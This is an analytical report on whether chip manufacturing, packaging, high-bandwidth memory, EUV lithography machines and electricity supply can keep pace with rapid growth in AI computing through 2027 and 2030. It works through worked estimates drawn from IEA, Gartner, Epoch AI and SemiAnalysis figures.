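If AI computing grew 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026 and efficiency improved by its usual factor of 1.34, the power used by AI chips grew about 1.9-fold. Most other estimates are close to that.

| Measure | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of specialized AI data centers (IEA) | 18 months to early 2026 | Over 2.1 times |
| Power of leading AI systems | 2019 to 2025 | 2.0 times |
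| Rated power of AI chips sold per quarter | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Electricity used by AI servers (Gartner) | 2025, and forecast for 2026 | 1.8 times |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centers (IEA) | 2025 | 1.5 times |

The IEA published its two figures in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). It tracked the most advanced AI sites by satellite and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. The market research firm Gartner (2026) estimates electricity use by type of server.

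The IEA's 50 percent growth in electricity use is hard to reconcile with the chip data. A 1.5-fold increase multiplied by 1.34 would mean that AI computing doubled in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's count of chips tripled. Epoch AI's early data are incomplete, which makes the starting stock too small and its growth too fast. The two sources also cover different equipment, since AI-focused data centers contain older machines and other hardware, and many AI chips run in ordinary data centers. These differences probably explain some of the discrepancy, but nobody has published the data needed to resolve it.

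### A small part that doubles and a large part that doesn't

Even at 50 percent a year, AI's power use would grow much faster than total data center capacity. The total grows more slowly because it is an average of its parts, weighted by their size:

growth of total = AI's share × growth of AI + other share × growth of the rest

Suppose, as an illustration, that AI uses 25 of the world's 100 gigawatts of data center power, and that its use doubles every year while the rest grows by 5 percent a year.

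| Year | AI (GW) | Everything else (GW) | Total (GW) | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 75 | 100 | |
| 1 | 50 | 79 | 129 | 29 percent |
| 2 | 100 | 83 | 183 | 42 percent |
| 3 | 200 | 87 | 287 | 57 percent |

The total grows faster every year even though neither AI nor the rest speeds up. AI's share rises from 25 to 39 percent in the first year and to 55 percent in the second, so its growth rate has more effect on the total. This is one reason Synergy Research Group could shorten its estimated doubling time from four years to three without any change in AI's growth rate.

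The illustration is close to current estimates. Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power, including servers, networks and cooling. Gartner puts worldwide data center power demand at 104 gigawatts in 2025, which makes AI's share about 29 percent. That share may be slightly too high, because some of the chips were not yet installed. At the illustration's growth rates, total demand would grow by 32 percent in the first year and 46 percent in the second.

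Gartner expects less than that, with an increase of 27 percent to 132 gigawatts in 2026. The difference comes from its growth rates for electricity use, which are 84 percent for AI servers and about 1 percent for conventional servers. Applied to 30 gigawatts for AI servers and 74 gigawatts for conventional ones, those rates give total growth of 25 percent.

Gartner's electricity estimates show the same effect in real data. They are in terawatt-hours (TWh), a measure of energy. A one-gigawatt load running all year uses 8.76 TWh. The total rose from about 387 TWh in 2024 to 447 in 2025, and Gartner forecasts 565 in 2026. The table shows how many percentage points each part adds to that growth.

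| Part | Share in 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Points added | Share in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 13 percent | 84 percent | 11.2 | 21 percent | 84 percent | 17.9 |
| Conventional servers | 49 percent | 1 percent | 0.4 | 43 percent | 1 percent | 0.5 |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 37 percent | 11 percent | 3.9 | 36 percent | 23 percent | 8.0 |
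| Total | | | 15.5 | | | 26.4 |

Electricity use by each kind of server grows at almost the same rate in both years, but growth in the total rises from 15.5 to 26.4 percent as AI servers become a larger part of it. Electricity use for cooling also grows faster, probably because AI servers produce more of the heat. Gartner expects growth in AI servers' electricity use to slow to 48 percent in 2027, but the total to grow by 24 percent because AI servers will make up a larger share of it by then.

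The IEA's figures lead to a similar starting point by another route. It projects that data centers' electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, gives the split, with AI-optimized data centers tripling their use and conventional ones adding 40 percent. If AI's part was *a* in 2025, then:

3*a* + 1.4 × (485 − *a*) = 950

This makes *a* about 170 TWh, or 35 percent of the total. The 2025 growth rates imply that AI-focused data centers used about 27 percent of the electricity in 2024, and that the others' electricity use grew by about 5 percent in 2025. Both numbers are close to the illustration's, but the IEA's total grew by only 17 percent because, in its figures, AI's part grew by 50 percent instead of doubling.

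Growth in ordinary servers is the most uncertain of these inputs. Gartner puts it at about 1 percent a year, while the IEA projected in 2025 that conventional servers' electricity use would grow by 9 percent a year to 2030. This uncertainty matters less than it did because AI's share of the total is now larger. If that share is 30 percent, raising the growth of everything else from 1 to 9 percent a year adds less than six percentage points to total annual growth.

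In 2026, AI computing grew about 2.6-fold while total data center power was on course to grow 1.27-fold, a difference of about a factor of two. That gap is a factor of 1.34 from more efficient chips multiplied by the remaining factor of 1.5 from slow growth in data centers' other power use. The second factor will shrink as AI takes up more of total data center power. If AI ever used nearly all of it, only efficiency would separate the two growth rates.

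### Which measure for which question

Megawatts are the right measure for grids and buildings, because a gigawatt of load needs the same power supply, transformers and cooling whether the racks hold H100s or B200s. Gartner's 447 TWh works out to an average of 51 gigawatts, about half of the 104 gigawatts of peak demand. The average is useful for estimating fuel use and electricity bills, while power lines have to be sized for the peak.

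For AI training and use, operations are a better measure of computing capacity than megawatts, although they understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents. A developer that replaces H100s with B200s gets 1.7 times as much computing from the same gigawatt, but the number of megawatts doesn't change.

For questions about finance, growth in computing power has to be converted into growth in spending. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more computing power each year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power sold by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 68 percent a year, close to the 70 percent growth in hyperscalers' capital spending. But performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, so the conversion can be far off in a single year.

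Using the wrong unit leads to large errors within a few years. Growth of 25 percent a year roughly doubles capacity in three years, while 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies it by almost 16. Applying the data center rate to AI computing would therefore underestimate it about eightfold, and applying the AI rate to the grid would overestimate the power needed by the same factor.

We can also use the identity to test forecasts made in different units. The IEA expects AI-focused electricity use to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25 percent a year. If efficiency keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, AI computing would then grow only about 1.7-fold a year and double every 16 months instead of every nine. A forecaster who expects computing to keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030 must expect either far more electricity use than the IEA does or much faster improvement in chip efficiency.

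## Can chip factories, packaging and memory keep up?

Chip factories can probably make enough chips for AI computing to keep growing about 2.5-fold a year through 2027, unless the memory shortage slows growth sooner. Part of the growth so far has come from giving AI chips a larger share of factory output, which leaves less for phones and PCs. Once that share stops rising, new factories and better designs together would support growth of only about 1.8-fold a year.

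### How many wafers a million chips take

TSMC names each generation of its manufacturing process in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use versions of the 5 nm process. Google's TPU v7 and Nvidia's Rubin use 3 nm.

The processor dies in leading AI chips measure about 800 square mm, close to the 858 square mm that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A common approximation gives the number of whole dies of area A that fit on a 300 mm wafer:

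dies per wafer = π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

Dividing the wafer's area by 800 gives 88 dies, and the second term subtracts about 24 that the round edge cuts off, leaving about 64. A million packages with two dies each therefore take about 31,000 wafers if every die works.

Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies made on advanced processes work, and large dies fail more often than small ones. At those yields, a million packages take between 37,000 and 62,000 wafers. The true number is slightly higher, because a failed packaging attempt also ruins the good dies in the package.

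Epoch AI estimates how many wafers TSMC makes by dividing the revenue TSMC reports for each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000. A million two-die packages would use 9 to 16 percent of that quarter's output.

| TSMC process | Wafers, 2024 | Wafers, 2025 | Growth | Growth from Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 |
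|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 0.71 million | 1.28 million | 79 percent | 33 percent |
| 5 nm and its variants | 1.53 million | 2.17 million | 41 percent | 27 percent |
| Both | 2.25 million | 3.45 million | 53 percent | 30 percent |

The last column better reflects the current pace because much of the growth between the two full years happened during 2024.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data center takes less than one.

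### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

AI chips used a small share of this output in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 12 percent of the world's most advanced processor wafers. Another version of the estimate is 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced wafers. Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four companies combined.

AI chips can therefore grow much faster than the factories, as long as other products give way:

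growth in AI computing = growth in all advanced wafers × growth in AI's share of them × growth in computing per wafer

TSMC's output of advanced wafers has recently grown about 30% a year. Computing per wafer also depends on the speed of each die. The A100 had one large die that provided 0.32 H100e, the H100 has one that provides 1.00, and each of the B200's two dies provides about 1.27. Speed per die therefore rose fourfold between mid-2020 and late 2024, or about 37% a year. Most of that gain came with the H100, which moved to a newer process, whereas the B200 uses a version of the H100's process.

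At those rates, AI's share has to grow 1.4-fold a year for AI computing to grow 2.5-fold (1.3 × 1.4 × 1.37 ≈ 2.5). The share grew about that fast in 2025, from 7 to 10 percent of TSMC's advanced wafers by Epoch AI's estimate. At that pace, it would pass 50 percent in 2030 and reach 75 percent in 2031. It could then rise little further, and growth in AI computing would fall toward 1.3 × 1.37, or about 1.8-fold a year.

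Capacity runs short earlier at 3 nm because the newest AI chips are all moving to that process at once. In a second interview, titled *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would take 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. The next table extends those figures, assuming that 3 nm capacity grows 30 percent a year and that AI takes all of it from 2028.

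| Year | AI's share of 3 nm wafers | Growth in AI's 3 nm wafers | Growth in AI computing, with 1.37-fold better dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 86 percent | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| 2028 | 100 percent | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 2029 | 100 percent | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

The real slowdown would probably be more gradual. Apple is moving its phone chips to the newer 2 nm process, and AI chips will follow later, which will give AI chipmakers another set of wafers to take over. TSMC may also refuse to give them as many wafers as they want. According to Patel, TSMC prefers to reserve capacity for ordinary server processors, whose sales grow more slowly but more steadily. When Google asked for more wafers for 2026, Patel says, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent more.

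The 60 percent figure also isn't comparable with Epoch AI's 10 to 12 percent. Even at the late-2025 rate, 60 percent of a year's 3 nm output is 960,000 wafers, almost three times as many as the four designers used for AI chips on all advanced processes in 2025. SemiAnalysis probably includes the CPUs, switches and network chips in AI servers, which Nvidia is also moving to 3 nm.

AI companies win the competition for wafers because they can pay much more. If 70 percent of dies work, a wafer that costs around $18,500 yields enough for 22 B200s, which sell for about $830,000 in total. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that Taiwanese chip designers have begun to receive notices of price increases for early 2027. An increase of 20 percent would add about $170 to the cost of a chip that sells for $37,000, while a phone maker with thin margins would find the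 increase much harder to absorb.

Spending more doesn't increase the supply of wafers in the short run, though. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) listed 3 nm wafers among the main shortages. By September, TSMC was short of both 3 nm and 2 nm capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Nvidia and Apple still dominated the supply, although Amazon had secured more 3 nm capacity for its own AI chips.

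### Packaging is short again

CoWoS joins dies on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but analysts estimate it in interposer wafers a month. The 2027 figure is a target reported in HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026).

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth, using midpoints |
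|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 | 90,000 to 110,000 | 1.4 times |
| 2027 (target) | 200,000 | 2.0 times |

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when AI chips used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. TSMC then added capacity, which reduced AI chips' share to 83–86 percent for the rest of 2025. In early 2026, Jensen Huang said people no longer talked much about CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, because the industry had "swarmed" the problem for two years.

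The relief was brief. By June, *AI hands foundries pricing power* (Chen, 2026) predicted a prolonged shortage, and the September report found both CoWoS and wafers in short supply. On October 27 the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times* reported that TSMC was preparing to charge up to 20 percent more for advanced packaging. Other packaging companies were planning increases of 10 to 20 percent as demand spread from GPUs to server CPUs and custom chips, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Several outlets carried the story, but they seem to rely on the same few supply-chain sources, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* noted that TSMC had not confirmed it.

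The reported increase would hardly affect what buyers pay. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges about $17,000 per wafer for the type of CoWoS that Blackwell uses. Even if a wafer held only ten packages, a 20 percent rise would add $340 to each. The reports matter more as a sign that customers want more packaging than TSMC can supply.

Counting wafers per month also overstates the growth in finished chips, because packages are getting larger. HardverFokusz.hu reports that TSMC is developing packages 9 and 14 times the size of a single lithography exposure. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 82 exposures, so it could hold at most nine of the smaller packages or five of the larger, and fewer in practice because of its round edge. Each large package contains more computing power, which offsets the lower number, but takes longer to assemble and test.

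Delivery times for packaging equipment have lengthened to between six and eight months, and new plants take three years to reach full production. Even so, TSMC had almost five times as much packaging capacity at the end of 2025 as two years earlier. Other companies can take on some of the work. Nvidia is expanding packaging with Amkor and SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, and Intel offers a competing technology called EMIB. Packaging is simpler than making the dies, so it is likely to remain the easiest of the three stages to expand.

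### Why memory is the tightest limit now

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM dies, the same basic kind of memory that phones and PCs use. The difference lies in how many connections it has. According to Patel, a stack of HBM4, the version in Rubin, moves 2,048 bits at a time, about ten billion times a second:

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.6 terabytes per second

Ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of the processor's edge would provide only 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, or 20 to 40 times less. A processor's edge is limited, so with ordinary memory much of its arithmetic capacity would sit idle waiting for data.

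HBM is faster than ordinary DRAM but takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so each gigabyte of HBM displaces three or four gigabytes that could have gone into phones or PCs. Newer AI chips also carry more HBM. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, an H200 has 141 and a B300 has 288. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that HBM rose from about half of an AI chip's component cost in early 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025.

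HBM has already been through what may soon happen to 3 nm wafers. The table splits the growth in purchases by the four large US chip designers into market growth and growth in their share of the market.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM sold worldwide | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9 times |
| Share used by the four designers | 66 percent | 90 percent | 1.4 times |
| HBM used by the four designers | $12 billion | $32 billion | 2.7 times |

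The four designers' share of HBM rose partly because US export controls largely ended China's purchases. In December 2024, just before the restrictions took hold, Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using nearly all the HBM in the world. Since then, their supply has been able to grow only when HBM production grows.

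Dollar figures can mislead because prices change, so it helps to measure memory by bandwidth as well. Epoch AI estimates that all the HBM shipped with AI chips has a combined bandwidth of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Faster memory and more memory in each chip both contribute to this growth.

Memory makers can still make more HBM by using wafers that would otherwise become ordinary DRAM, and they have probably done so on a large scale. Nvidia and Google sold more than twice as much computing power in mid-2026 as a year earlier, and recent Nvidia chips contain more memory than their predecessors. HBM output must therefore have risen steeply too, except to the extent that the companies drew on stockpiles.

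Consumers are paying for the shift. Patel said a gigabyte of DRAM had risen from $3 or $4 to about $12, adding around $100 to the cost of an iPhone's memory. SemiAnalysis projected that smartphone sales, once 1.4 billion a year, would fall to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Even if these steep forecasts prove right, halving phone sales would free less than half of the memory in phones, because cheap phones account for most of the lost sales and contain less memory than expensive ones.

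More memory factories would solve the problem, but memory makers started building them late. They lost money in 2023, and Patel says they built no new factories for three or four years. They began again only after prices rose. Since a memory factory takes two years to build, Patel expects little new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought an existing factory in Taiwan, while SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to fit more production into their current sites.

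Equipment orders suggest that the expansion is large. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of ASML's July call with investors, says that ASML expected its 2026 machine sales to rise by more than 75 percent for memory makers and more than 25 percent for makers of advanced processors. Epoch AI reports that the three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

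### Will ASML's machines set the limit by 2030?

Advanced processors and modern DRAM depend on EUV lithography, so a shortage of ASML's EUV machines would affect both. Patel argues that these machines will become the tightest limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029.

The argument starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of data center capacity filled with Rubin chips. Patel puts them at 55,000 wafers of 3 nm, 6,000 of 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. A 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about two million. A machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

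75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Making the chips for a one-gigawatt data center therefore takes about three and a half machines a year. The machines cost $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion.

The world had 250 to 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to around 700. If all of them were used only for AI chips, they could make 200 gigawatts' worth of chips a year.

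That limit is far above the roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity that Patel estimates the United States is adding in 2026. But the power of AI chips sold has been growing about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, 20 gigawatts in 2026 would become 137 in 2029 and 261 in 2030. Phones, PCs and other products will also need some of the machines. If three-quarters of them make AI chips, demand would reach the limit in 2029, as Patel predicts.

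ASML's own plans are more ambitious than Patel's forecast. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, ASML said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to raise that capacity by 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. The table adds the resulting machines to the 275 existing ones. For 2029 and 2030, it shows two cases, one with no further expansion and one with continued growth of 30 percent a year.

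| Year | Patel's forecast | ASML's plan | Total in place by year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 65 | 340 |
| 2027 | 80 | 85 | 425 |
| 2028 | | 110 | 535 |
| 2029 | | 110 to 143 | 645 to 677 |
| 2030 | Just over 100 | 110 to 186 | 755 to 863 |

ASML would reach the output Patel expected for 2030 about two years early. The total number of machines installed in 2030 would rise much less, by 8 to 23 percent, because it includes machines from earlier years. Under this plan, the total grows about 25 percent a year until 2028, which fits the recent 30 percent growth in TSMC's wafers if each machine also gets somewhat faster.

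Patel's estimate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt may be too high. A gigawatt of IT load supports about 480,000 B200s. Their dies would take 15,000 wafers if every die worked, or 30,000 if only half did. The other chips in a Rubin server explain some of the difference, but Patel gives no breakdown. If a gigawatt took 30,000 wafers, it would need about two and a half machines instead of three and a half.

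The calculation also leaves out improvements in speed, as Patel acknowledges. ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, and it sells upgrades for older machines. Its service and upgrade business brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

If demand grows 1.9-fold a year, these corrections delay the limit only a little. ASML's faster expansion delays it by up to four months, the lower wafer estimate by about five, and machines that are 20 percent faster by three or four. Together they double the gigawatts of chips that the machines can supply and delay the limit by about a year, from 2029 to 2030. Patel's conclusion therefore holds even if the inputs are far off. It depends much more on whether demand will still be nearly doubling each year by then.

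ASML can't easily build many more machines. Each one contains about 18 precise mirrors, most of them from the German company Zeiss, where Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people do this work. ASML assembles a machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it there, which takes many months. Patel also says that suppliers that remember earlier slumps don't believe demand will be as large as AI companies describe, so each expands a little less than its customers ask.

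That caution seems to be fading. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. He said the company was looking for ways to exceed the 30 percent increase for 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some customers want to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

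None of the ways around EUV looks likely to add enough capacity before 2030. Dwarkesh Patel suggested returning to the 7 nm process, which doesn't require EUV. Dylan Patel replied that 7 nm chips would perform worse than their raw speed indicates, because spreading a model across more and slower chips means moving more data between them. For example, Blackwell runs some large models up to 20 times as fast as Hopper, a far bigger gap than the difference in arithmetic speed. 3D DRAM, a future memory design, could yield many more bits from each EUV pass, but memory makers don't expect it until the end of the decade or later.

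New sources of machines are also some way off. ASML's next-generation machines, called High NA, are in addition to the 65 standard ones. Intel now uses High NA for some layers of a PC processor, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to make them in large numbers.

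### Nvidia's bet on its suppliers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagrees with Patel about how long these limits will last. In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years. He thinks suppliers only need a clear sign of demand, and that even production of EUV machines is easy to scale up within that time. He also said that Nvidia had the supply chain for a business of "a trillion dollars in scale" over the next several years.

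In October 2026, Nvidia announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts to expand supply and reserve production capacity (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). The extra supply is due from 2027 through 2028.

More agreements followed on November 17. According to Nvidia, the Taiwanese company Kinsus plans to increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Kinsus makes package substrates, the small circuit boards on which finished chip packages sit. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, with the full increase due in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia also made a substrate agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and expanded its packaging work with Amkor and SPIL.

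Kinsus's plan amounts to doubling every year, which is fast enough to keep up with AI demand. But it covers only substrates, which are easier to make than processor or memory dies. The announcement names TSMC as a partner but gives no comparable increase in TSMC's 3 nm wafers, and it lists no new agreement with an HBM supplier.

The trillion-dollar claim is plausible. By the time of the interview, Nvidia had promised to buy almost $100 billion of wafers, memory and packaging, and SemiAnalysis expected that figure to reach $250 billion. A B200 contains about $6,400 of components and sells for $37,000. At that ratio, $100 billion of components would produce about $580 billion of chip sales, and $250 billion would produce $1.4 trillion. Higher memory prices have since lowered the ratio, but even if components cost twice as much, $250 billion of them would produce about $720 billion of sales.

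Nvidia forecasts $108 billion in data center revenue for a single quarter. At that rate, its data center revenue would total a trillion dollars in a little over two years without any growth. If Huang meant a trillion dollars over several years, the supply chain could deliver it even if output stopped growing. It would need to produce well above today's level only if he meant a trillion a year.

The record so far partly supports Huang. Suppliers responded to the packaging shortage within two years, although it returned once demand caught up. The HBM shortage began in 2025 and will probably last through 2027, which would put it at the upper end of Huang's range. ASML has seen the demand and raised its plans, but it still expects to fall short in 2028. Suppliers expand when customers commit, but ASML is adding about 30 percent a year while Nvidia's sales have roughly doubled.

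Nvidia's commitments also affect who gets scarce parts. SemiAnalysis expected the company to have more than 70 percent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers by 2027, partly because it ordered before Google and Amazon did. Paying for new production lines, as at Kinsus, adds to the world's supply, while reserving capacity in an existing factory only makes Nvidia's own supply more secure.

### The tightest limits in 2027 and 2030

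| Rank | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory | EUV machines |
| 2 | 3 nm wafers | Factories for advanced processors |
| 3 | Packaging | Memory |
| 4 | EUV machines | Packaging |

Memory is the tightest limit in 2027 because AI already uses almost all the HBM and few new factories will open before the end of that year. Prices support this ranking, since DRAM prices have about tripled while the reported increases for wafers and packaging are at most 20 percent, though TSMC has long charged less than it could. Wafers rank second because some can still be shifted to AI from other products. Packaging ranks third because supply should improve if TSMC gets near its target of 200,000 wafers a month. EUV machines rank last because, as Patel points out, chipmakers will lack finished factory space to put them in.

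The ranking of these limits for 2030 is less certain. Chipmakers have time to build factories and packaging plants by then if they start by 2027, and the memory factories now under construction should be running. More factory space will require more EUV machines, which ASML will probably add more slowly than AI companies would like. But if demand for AI chips is growing by only 30 or 40 percent a year by then, ASML's current plans would be nearly enough, and EUV would rank lower among the limits.

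## Can electricity and buildings keep up?

Electricity and buildings can probably keep up with the supply of AI chips through 2027, although many projects will open late. Companies that can't get a grid connection in time generate their own power on site. They can afford to pay twice the usual price for electricity because it makes up so little of the cost of AI computing. The outlook for 2030 is much less certain, because estimates of how much generating capacity these companies can install on site by then differ roughly tenfold.

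### What a million B300s need

Nvidia's B300 has a rated power of 1,400 watts, so a million of them draw 1.4 gigawatts at full power. The whole site needs more than twice as much. Epoch AI calculates the total for Blackwell racks in three steps. CPUs, links between chips and other server parts raise the chips' power by a factor of 1.53. Network switches and other equipment outside the servers add a factor of 1.14. Cooling and electrical losses add a factor of 1.4 at peak load:

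1.4 GW × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 3.4 GW

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a factor of about 1.2 for cooling and losses at hyperscalers, which lowers the total to 2.9 gigawatts.

This estimate can be checked against Colossus 2, the Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites a regulatory filing in which the company reported 220 megawatts for 110,000 B300 chips, apparently measured at the server. That is 2,000 watts per chip, or 1.43 times the chip's rating instead of 1.53. At that rate, a site with a million chips would need 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts.

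A million B300s need about 3 gigawatts of power and, at an average load of 60 to 80 percent, use 16 to 21 TWh a year. If all the chips Nvidia sold between May and July 2026 were B300s, they would need about 5 gigawatts of site power.

### How much power data centers will need

The IEA expects data centers to use about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. Gartner's forecast for that year is at least a quarter higher than the IEA's, according to Tom's Hardware.

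The most detailed official estimate for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with support from the Department of Energy. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers used 4.7 percent of the country's electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8 percent in 2030. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimates 9 to 17 percent for 2030, according to Quartz.

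| Forecast | Area | Recent figure | 2030 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | 14 percent |
| Gartner | World | 447 TWh (2025) | Over 1,200 TWh | About 22 percent |
| Smith and colleagues | US | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh | 22 percent |
| EPRI | US | | 390 to 800 TWh | |
| 451 Research | US | 61.8 GW (2025) | 134.4 GW | 17 percent |

Smith and colleagues count the servers and AI chips that companies ship, multiply the counts by the average power of each, and add the power used by cooling and other equipment. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that EPRI starts from existing and announced construction projects and assumes a certain share of them will open.

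The Berkeley estimate for 2030 ranges from 521 to 843 TWh, and the largest uncertainty is how heavily the chips will be used. For this estimate, Smith and colleagues assume that servers running finished models have a utilization of 20 percent and use 20 percent of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30 percent adds 133 TWh, while cutting chip shipments by 15 percent subtracts only 71 TWh. The IEA's 2025 forecast for the United States was much lower, at about 430 TWh, and Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about future shipments. Their figure may be somewhat high because they assume that all custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, go to American data centers.

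Using 649 TWh a year means drawing an average of 74 gigawatts. Data centers draw only about half the power their grid connections can carry, because operators keep a margin for backup and maintenance. They would need about 148 gigawatts of connections in 2030, which means adding 17.4 gigawatts a year from 2024. Other customers also need new supply. Data centers accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, but Smith and colleagues expect their share to be only a third between 2024 and 2030.

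None of these forecasts shows what would happen if AI computing kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The Berkeley model uses a forecast in which AI chip shipments rise from seven million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, or about 18 percent a year. The model also leaves out grid power shortages.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says that US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the current trend continues. That looks too low for the trend it describes, in which power needs double every year. Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 30 gigawatts for the end of 2025 and a US share of about 72 percent suggest about 22 gigawatts in the United States. If that doubled every year, it would pass 100 gigawatts in early 2028 and approach 700 by the end of 2030. The entire US grid has a capacity of about 1,000 gigawatts, so growth in AI's power use almost certainly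 has to slow before then.

### From empty land to a running data center

A developer needs land, permits, a building, a power supply and the equipment to distribute that power. Much of this work can happen at the same time, so the slowest part sets the opening date.

Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step. A utility has to check whether its power plants and lines can handle the new load, then build whatever is missing. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, so a one-gigawatt data center can add more demand at a single point than the whole city. The IEA finds that applications are overwhelming planning systems, and it recommends changing how grid operators manage their queues. Developers also apply for more power than they use at first, which makes it harder for utilities to decide what to build.

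Transformers lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. The IEA warns that AI may strain the supply of transformers and power electronics, partly because racks are becoming denser. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. Some of this equipment depends on materials from a small number of producers, notably in China.

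Gas turbines have the longest waits, and orders for them rose 70 percent in 2025. Only three companies make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, which use waste heat to generate extra electricity. Together, the three can produce about 60 gigawatts of turbines a year for all their customers. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, says Google's spending in 2026 includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, a wait of two to three years. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, cited Musk as saying that delivery times for the blades of one turbine run past 2030.

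Construction itself can be much quicker. GlobeSt (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Colossus 2 was faster still:

| Date | Progress at Colossus 2 | IT load |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Workers begin clearing land beside an existing building | None |
| October 2025 | First group of chips starts running | 239 MW |
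| April 2026 | Second group starts running | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Next expansion starts running | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | Third building opens | 1,531 MW |

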